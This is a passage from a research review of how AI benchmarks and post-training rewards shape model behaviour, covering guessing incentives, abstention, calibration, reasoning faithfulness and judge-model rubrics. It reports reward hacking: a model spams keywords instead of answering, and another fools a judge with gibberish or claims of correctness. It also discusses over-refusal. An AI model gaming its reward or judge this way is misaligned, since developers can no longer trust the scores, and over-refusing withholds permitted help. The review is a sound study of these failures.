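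BBQ's accuracy score is misleading as a measure of bias because it also depends on how well a model reasons. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet two of the three releases that reported it included no other bias result from the study's list.

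Desai and colleagues also found that, across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether a judge model did the scoring was a better predictor of which tests agreed than the quality they were meant to measure. However, the judge-scored tests were refusal tests, so it is hard to tell whether they agreed because of how they were scored or what they measured. One multiple-choice refusal test gives clearer evidence, because it ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests.

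The results for agents are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents tend towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a general chatbot rating. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation depended on the scoring formula. On R-Judge, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16.

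A small sample of models can give a misleading correlation between safety tests. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents complete harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, but it was 0.02 with 18 models. AgentHarm's score is also an imperfect measure of intent because it depends on how much of the harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18.

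### Honesty and the reward for guessing

Most factual tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which favours guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, the first model guesses and is right a quarter of the time, for a total of 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The second says "I don't know" to all 40. The table shows both models' scores under different penalties for a wrong answer.

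| Points lost for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that abstains | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 | 0% confidence |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 25% |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| 3 | −20 | 60 | 75% |

If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores zero, then a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k), so the penalty k sets how confident a model should be before it answers.

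Real models show the same reversal. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

When only right answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it is wrong almost three times as often. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

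OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says the test records unattempted questions separately, so anyone can rescore the results with a penalty for wrong answers without collecting new data. Conventions about which number to report seem to matter more here than the effort of collecting data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want to change how popular benchmarks are graded instead of adding specialised tests of false statements, which would have little influence alongside the popular ones.

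Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even from error-free text, so grading can't be the original cause of these errors. Their proof uses a base model to classify statements as true or false, where the false ones are random. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus terms that are usually small. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument about grading is meant to explain why these errors survive post-training.

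Changing the grading may not solve the problem, because developers don't have to train models to maximise benchmark scores. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions while the usual leaderboards still favoured guessing. Developers can therefore resist the pressure from benchmarks, and measuring its effect requires experiments that train models with and without a reward for abstaining.

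A penalty for wrong answers also works only if a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% confident in answers that are right half of the time. With a penalty of 3 points, it would still answer, because the expected gain at 90% confidence is 0.6 points per question, but it would actually lose one point per question on average.

Too large a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to say "I don't know" too often, a problem similar to over-refusal. With a penalty of 1, both of OpenAI's models would score below zero on SimpleQA, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would score higher than either. Someone has to choose the penalty for each use, since a wrong guess matters more for a drug dose than for a pub quiz. Penalizing wrong answers doesn't help with open-ended advice, which has no answer key.

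### Conduct without an accepted cheap test

For some kinds of conduct, the available scores cover only a small part of what people want.

| Conduct | Available cheap score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Being good for a user over months | Ratings of single replies | Dependence, and what happens after the conversation |
| Supporting a vulnerable person | Refusal of requests about self-harm | Whether the person felt understood and got help |
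| Disagreeing when the user is wrong | Multiple-choice sycophancy tests | Gradual flattery in a long conversation |
| Respecting local norms | Translated English prompts | Harms specific to a language or culture |
| Avoiding unforeseen harms | None | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |

Sycophancy shows why having a test isn't enough. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a model can be polite without endorsing a false claim, and that a scorer that checks for agreement may confuse the two. They recommend measuring agreement, correctness and calibration separately, and changing the user's stated opinion to see whether the answer changes with it. A program can do much of this for questions with known answers, but it is harder when someone asks for an opinion on a business plan. Some of the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of ChatGPT in 2025 came in response to requests like this.

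Unforeseen harms are the hardest to score because a benchmark needs a definition of failure before testing begins. Yu and colleagues classed only two of their 210 benchmarks as able to reveal entirely unexpected behaviour. One of these has models interact with each other, which can reveal problems such as herding that don't appear when each model works alone. Open-ended searches like this can find new failures, but they don't produce a stable score that a developer could use as a reward.

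Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark to show how a better test of support for vulnerable people might work. It covers mental-health conversations with American teenagers, some of whom reveal a problem only indirectly or over several messages. A judge model scores the replies on qualities such as building trust and responding to what the teenager says. Its ratings exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items, and many disagreements arose because the expert noticed meaning the teenager hadn't stated.

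The researchers then combined the scores with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot and how serious each problem is. In conversations about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mostly because far more teenagers use it. Even this unusually careful benchmark doesn't follow any real teenagers, and Yu and colleagues say their figures don't estimate how many people were harmed.

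## Training experiments: what happens to behaviours that are not rewarded

In several experiments since 2025, researchers have trained a model with a known reward and measured how its other behaviours changed. The unrewarded behaviours got worse in some experiments and improved in others.

### Rewarding keywords and word counts

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues trained models to obey constraints that a short program can check, such as using a given word at least three times. The usual test of this skill, IFEval, has only 25 types of constraint, and even some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80%. The researchers suspected that models had learned those 25 types instead of the general skill, so they built IFBench, a test with 58 new types, including one that asks for twice as many statements as questions. Leading models of the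 time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on it.

The main experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 that had already been through fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers took requests from Tulu 3's fine-tuning data and attached several constraints to each, drawn from IFEval and from 29 new types that don't appear in IFBench. The reward added up the constraints that a reply satisfied, whether or not the reply answered the request.

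| Test | Before | Constraint reward only | Reward model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (familiar constraints) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general replies, scored by a judge model) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 | Not given |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | Not given |

The model became much better at following constraints, including types it had not been trained on. Its exam scores barely changed, but its score for general replies fell by more than a third.

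Verifiable rewards don't always have this effect. The released Tulu 3 was trained from the same starting point, using RLVR on a mix of maths and format constraints. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose slightly, to 34.5, while its IFEval score rose by only 1.3 points. The loss therefore seems to depend on how hard and how exclusively developers train on constraints.

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each model's replies answered the underlying request, ignoring the constraints. The original model scored higher than the trained one on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a constraint such as never repeating a word makes a recipe worse. But AlpacaEval 2 uses ordinary requests, so constraints can't explain the trained model's lower score there.

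In one extreme case, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit. The reply also had to have at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and five keywords, one of them at least five times. The model produced this, in bold, over and over:

> call implement physical shoulder interview interview

The correct answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, but the model would have received no reward for giving it. This is reward hacking, and it happened because the reward checked whether the response met the constraints in the prompt but not whether it answered the question.

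As a remedy, the researchers added a reward model that scores general quality. If a reply had received some reward for following its constraints, it gained a point when the reward model scored it above 7, which is roughly average, and lost half a point otherwise. A reply that had received no reward for constraints got no bonus, so the model couldn't increase its reward by giving a pleasant answer that ignored them. This recovered about 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but kept only 45% of the gain on IFEval and 24% of the gain on IFBench.

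These percentages are rough, because the mixed run also used fewer attempts per prompt and may have been shorter. The reward model and AlpacaEval 2 are both automatic stand-ins for human preference, so people may find the recovery less complete than it looks.

Transfer was uneven even among constraints. When the researchers left one category at a time out of training, omitting rules about capital letters or detectable formats made almost no difference to IFEval scores, but omitting length limits or keywords lowered them much more. A developer couldn't safely assume that training on some constraints would cover the rest, even though they are all closely related and a program can check each one.

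### Questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether rewarding only correct answers, which encourages guessing, makes models stop saying "I don't know". They trained four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They then asked the models questions with no answer, such as word problems with a missing fact and questions about where aliens live.

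Few of the models declined often even before training, and all of them declined less afterwards. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by, for instance, deleting a key fact or making it vague. The reward for these problems was 1 if the model replied "I don't know" and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often each model declined to answer after the two kinds of training.

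| Model | Word problems: ordinary training | Word problems: 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: ordinary training | Factual questions: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on ordinary maths usually fell by five percentage points or less, though it fell by ten on one small test. Accuracy fell further with more unanswerable problems. When they made up half of the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was about 45%, compared with 55% after ordinary training.

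It is hard to tell whether the strong results on factual questions show transfer from maths, because all the factual questions in the study were unanswerable and all the answerable questions were maths. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100% on them. The scoring program also checked only for the exact phrase the prompt had told the models to use, so a reply that instead explained what was missing would have counted as a failure.

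*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention more broadly, to include pointing out a false assumption or a missing detail. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. A judge model decided whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

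Because the developers of Tulu 3 released a copy of the model after each stage of training, Kirichenko and colleagues could see which stage changed its behaviour. Fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention for most types of question, and the RLVR stage then reduced it. The exception was questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, where abstention fell sharply during fine-tuning, before any verifiable reward was used. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few questions of this kind. If so, a gap in the data caused the drop without any reward being involved.

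The study's headline figure, an average 24% fall in abstention among reasoning models, is weaker evidence about the effect of rewards. It comes from comparing two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the chat models they started from. Both learned to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning, so no program rewarded their answers.

The latest version of *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that such side effects are "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR". It compares ordinary chat models with reasoning models on factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect. The last two columns cover only questions that all the compared models attempted.

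| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.60 |
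| DeepSeek-V3, chat | 480 | 27.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.32 |

In the Qwen models, fine-tuning on written reasoning was enough to remove nearly all unanswered questions, and versions trained with reinforcement learning did similarly. DeepSeek-R1 also left far fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3, but its confidence matched its accuracy better than V3's did. R1's developers also used fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of these differences. A question counted as unanswered whenever the scorer couldn't find an answer in the reply, so part of each drop could also come from clearer formatting.

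Training may change what models report more than what they can detect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally recognise, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to report when it isn't.

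If so, the behaviour should be fairly easy to restore. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, an instruction describing when not to answer increased abstention without causing many more unnecessary refusals. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a reward aimed at something other than abstention can also increase it, in models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters.

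### Adding calibration to the reward

A model can also answer a question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that it covered both:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and q is the model's stated confidence. The penalty, (q − c)², is the Brier score for a single answer. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. A model that is right with probability p and states confidence p earns p² on average, so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

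Some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that was 50% sure of its best answer would earn −0.19 on average by giving that answer and stating 50% confidence. It would earn more, a score of 0, by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence.

The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on these questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and maths.

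| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward had the calibration errors it would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. It was right 63.0% of the time on the trained task, which gives an error of 37%, and 53.9% of the time elsewhere, which gives about 46%. Training seems to have harmed calibration elsewhere, and probably improved it on the trained task only because the model was right more often. The researchers asked this model for its confidence only during testing, so training had never rewarded it for being honest about its doubts.

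Adding calibration to the reward lowered accuracy on the trained task by about one percentage point and roughly halved the calibration error on the other tests. It needed no new data, because the same answer key can be used to score both the answers and the model's confidence. In a second experiment, on maths, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Both experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model and questions with known answers. They show that a developer who had left calibration out of the reward could easily add it, at least for factual questions.

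### Reasoning that nobody scores

A reward for the final answer also ignores the reasoning that comes before it. People may read a model's reasoning to find errors or signs of bad intentions, which works only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two qualities of it:

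- **Causal importance:** The researchers cut the reasoning short at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If its final answer was already just as likely near the start, the rest of the reasoning made little difference.
- **Sufficiency:** They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini. The reasoning counted as sufficient if that model reached the same answer with and without seeing the original question.

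Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzles and short problems, with a program scoring only the final answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the sufficiency of that reasoning fell on 17. Both reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, for example, the model learned to write out its calculations. On problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, it got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

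Low causal importance isn't necessarily a fault, because some tasks don't need written reasoning. The researchers trained another copy of the model to answer without it. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this copy was on average about five points more accurate than the one that reasoned, but on the other tasks it was 18 points less accurate. The model therefore seems to have stopped relying on its reasoning mainly on tasks where reasoning helped little. The reasoning it still writes on those tasks can mislead a reader who takes it for an explanation of the answer.

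Two remedies worked. On eight tasks where the model's reasoning was very poor, the researchers first fine-tuned it on 64 examples written by o3-mini, then applied the usual reward. Causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and sufficiency at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy was also higher. The other remedy was to add either measure to the reward, which generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same.

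A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning. The researchers checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

### Maths training and other abilities

Most experiments so far have looked for damage to behaviours that training does not reward. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether maths training makes a model better at other things, and whether the training method matters. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. One copy learned by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The table shows average scores on four tests of each type, calculated from the individual results.

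| Type of test | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved maths and other reasoning. But fine-tuning more than halved the average score on tests that need little reasoning, while reinforcement learning raised it. On IFEval, fine-tuning lowered the score from 69.2 to 42.3, and reinforcement learning raised it to 70.0. The researchers found the same broad pattern in more than 20 existing models of different sizes and designs.

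Some of these changes may have little to do with ability. About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning under reinforcement learning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Fine-tuning produced a similar rise. A base model often fails to answer in the form a test expects, so any training on questions and answers could raise its score. The fine-tuned model scored only 1.7 and 2.3 on two other tests, possibly because the scorer couldn't read its answers.

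In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on two smaller models and again found that fine-tuning did more damage. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 before maths training, 30.1 after fine-tuning, and 76.1 after reinforcement learning instead. On science questions, it scored 86.9 before training, 79.4 after fine-tuning, and 90.7 after reinforcement learning.

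Reinforcement learning may change a model less than fine-tuning does because the model practises on its own answers, whereas fine-tuning pushes it towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning caused larger changes in the model's internal activity and choice of words. Shi, Han and colleagues identified a small set of internal features that were more active when the model trained with reinforcement learning solved a problem the base model had failed. Suppressing these features made the trained model worse at unrelated tasks, and strengthening them made the base model better. This suggests training partly brought out abilities the base model already had.

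These results make it less clear that automatic rewards cause the damage to unrewarded behaviours. A developer who has only maths data may harm other behaviours less by rewarding correct answers than by training the model to imitate solutions. But nearly all the tests in the two studies give credit for right answers and no credit for declining to answer. A model that had become more willing to guess could do well on them, so these gains are compatible with the losses in abstention and calibration.

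### From office work to software engineering

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example of transfer between two practical skills. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, they trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, scheduling and searching for documents. None of the tasks involved software engineering. A program checked the files and records at the end of each task, and the reward was the fraction of requirements the model had met.

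| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in real code) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test of the code also rose, from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112.

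Ritchie and colleagues argue that long tasks teach a model to keep track of its goal and check its work, whatever the subject. In one office task, the original model built a list of 44 history books without checking whether it had read the whole catalogue, while the trained model compared two versions of the catalogue first. In a coding task, the original model moved some functions and stopped. The trained model also searched for other code that still used the old ones.

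The study can't show that the reward caused these improvements. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and it may have picked up better habits from those. They trained only one model, once, and didn't compare training on office tasks with an equal amount of training on coding. They also work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits if such data proves widely useful. Still, the model improved at coding even though nobody had written a coding task or a coding reward for this training.

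### When transfer helped and when it hurt

| Rewarded behaviour | Improved without a reward | Changed little | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format constraints | New types of constraint | School maths, general knowledge | General replies |
| Correct maths answers | Science, coding | Common sense in one model | Declining unanswerable questions |
| Correct answers to factual questions | None found | Accuracy on other subjects | Calibration on other subjects |
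| Correct answers to puzzles | Quality of reasoning on some tasks | Not summarised | Quality of reasoning on almost half |
| Completed office tasks | Tool use, software engineering | None found | None found |

Transfer was usually positive when the new task required the same skill as the rewarded one, such as working carefully through a long problem. It was negative when the reward favoured the opposite behaviour, as a reward for correct answers favours guessing over declining to answer, or when a reply could earn full marks without the unrewarded quality, as with the flower shop. In the earlier incentive model, t is therefore positive for some pairs of behaviours and negative for others, even within one training run. A team that tested a maths-trained model only on science and coding could miss that it had stopped declining questions it could not answer.

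Researchers could also reduce the losses fairly easily once they measured them. They added unanswerable problems, a calibration term, a reward model or a few dozen good examples, and usually gave up little accuracy. Format constraints were the exception, since restoring general quality meant losing over half of the gain. For the other behaviours, the cost of scoring is a weak reason to leave them out.

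Most of the controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and a single type of reward. Leading models are far larger and train on many kinds of task at once, which could weaken these effects. The smallest model in Shi, Zhao and Song's study was the slowest to learn to decline, so results from small models may not apply to larger ones. But leading developers also train for much longer, which gives a model more opportunity to exploit whatever its reward leaves out.

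Researchers scored most of the side effects automatically too. They used a judge model to measure the fall in general replies, phrase matching to measure refusals, and another language model to assess whether reasoning was sufficient. People checked samples of some of these scores, but nobody asked users whether the trained models served them worse. The experiments therefore cover unrewarded behaviours that are easy to score automatically. They don't measure whether training on maths or format constraints helps or harms behaviours that are hard to score, such as giving advice that still helps a year later.

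## Judge models and rubrics as scores for open-ended behaviour

Judge models offer an obvious answer to the worry about omission, because they can read a response and grade almost any quality that someone can describe. Tact, clarity and caution had no automatic score when developers had only answer keys and unit tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, presents rubrics as a way to use reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check. The A.X K2 team already trains on a judge's safety ratings. If such scores are cheap and accurate enough to train on, developers have little reason to leave a behaviour out because of the cost of scoring it.

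### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, based on a reference answer. The rubrics had seven or eight criteria on average. The model that wrote each rubric also labelled its criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfalls (mistakes to avoid), and one version of the method gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

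Suppose someone asks, "I take warfarin and I have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it makes bleeding more likely. The table shows an invented rubric and a judge's verdicts on two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 0.7 | Met | Met |
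| Lists at least three signs of internal bleeding | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Avoids telling the user to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Total | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Score | | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Training then uses the rubric as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the question (16 in this study).
2. The judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
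3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight.
4. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Answer A is four sentences long and adds that a sudden, severe headache in someone on warfarin needs emergency care because it may be a brain bleed. Answer B is 600 words long and recommends a daily vitamin K supplement to prevent bleeding. Vitamin K counteracts warfarin, so this advice could lead to a clot. Answer B still gets full marks because no criterion mentions vitamin K, while A gets no credit for its most important warning. If the group's average score lies between the two, training makes B more likely and A less likely.

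A sixth criterion, "contains no medical errors", with a weight of 1.0 would reverse the order, giving A 0.85 and B 0.78. This works only if the judge model has the relevant knowledge of vitamin K and detects one incorrect sentence among 600 words. Answer A would still get no credit for the warning about severe headaches unless someone thought to add a criterion for that too.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a further problem with adding up weights: an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the marks on easier ones. In the invented rubric, an answer that calls ibuprofen safe but meets the other four criteria scores 0.72, while one that only warns, correctly, against ibuprofen scores 0.53. A developer can award marks for certain criteria only when an answer meets all of them. The developer can also have the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark,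 which worked better than adding weights in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

### Evidence that judges can fill the gap

Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when the judge simply marked each answer out of ten during training, 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. Doctors' rubrics gave 34.8%, so a developer may not need experts to write every rubric. But model-written rubrics gave only 32.0% when they were written without reference answers.

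GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in this study and marked the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit its marking errors could have earned high rewards and also scored well on HealthBench. This objection applies less to a multiple-choice science exam, on which rubric training raised scores by up to 7% relative to training on direct marks.

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence that a judge can cover what programs miss. They trained models on about 22,000 instructions with an average of six constraints each. Short programs checked the length, format and keyword constraints. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged the other 78% or so, such as whether a reply had the right style. The reward was the average of the two verdicts. The table shows results for an early version of Tulu 3 on three tests of instruction following.

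| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Programs and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Judge only, without length, format or keywords | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Judge only, for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |

On CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints, the model scored 72 when trained with the judge. Without the judge it scored 59, lower than before training. Rewarding only the constraints that a program could check seems to have made the model worse at others, and the judge more than made up for this. Checking constraints with programs still helped on IFEval, where most constraints are easy to check by rule and language models are poor at counting words.

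The same training raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score for general replies from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' model fell by more than a third, to 21.3, after training on format constraints alone. This contrast is weaker support for judges than it looks, because the two models finished at about the same level and Peng and colleagues' model started much lower. A second model in Peng and colleagues' study fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

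Judging with QwQ-32B took eight processors and about 80% of the time in each training step, so Peng and colleagues trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to imitate its verdicts. The smaller judge ran on one processor, and the model trained with it scored 80.0, 52.7 and 70 on the three tests, not far behind the model trained with QwQ-32B.

### How cheap a judge can be

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared twelve judges by training Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial rubrics. Three leading models graded the results. Judging a thousand medical answers cost about 45 cents with Google's open model Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, scoring the 840,000 outputs in the earlier Olmo 3 estimate would cost about $380 with Gemma and $112,000 with Opus.

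On average, models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored about one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge for each test. Choosing the cheapest judge that met a minimum standard of accuracy left an average gap of about three points, but the gap was 6.2 points on one medical test, where that choice achieved less than half of the available improvement.

The next table shows how some judges did on the harder medical questions. Agreement is the F1 score for matching the three leading models' verdicts.

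| Judge used in training | Agreement | Score of the trained 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 28 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8 |
| No training | | 16 |

A developer who chose a judge only by how often it agreed with the leading models could have picked one that made the trained model much worse. Qwen3 8B agreed with them as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but training with Qwen3 8B as the judge cut the model's score to half of what it was before training. Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain why. Agreement did help to identify very poor judges. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest model's replies shrank from about 800 tokens to one.

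The reported cost saving of about 99% is relative to the three leading models, which Plesner and colleagues used only to grade the tests. They didn't train a model with those three as judges, so the study can't show whether paying for them would have produced a better result. They also ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. The legal and financial answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, the maximum allowed, and they could not tell whether the additions were useful detail or padding. Several of the researchers work at Handshake AI, which supplies training data and would benefit if training on rubrics became cheaper.

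### Judges that give credit too easily

Even a judge that is given the correct answer can fail during training. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that programs comparing maths answers with a key wrongly rejected about 14% of the correct ones. For instance, a program may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". Having a small language model recheck the rejected answers raised the trained model's average maths score from 55.1 to 58.3.

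The researchers then fine-tuned the small judge to make it more accurate. Among the answers that the program had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of those it accepted were correct. But about 450 steps into training a model with this judge, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the model did not. The model had learned that the judge would often accept a single bracket or a long run of gibberish. Fine-tuning had also made the judge easier to fool with openings such as a claim that the answer was correct. Two other judges, which gave a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, resisted the main tricks almost completely.

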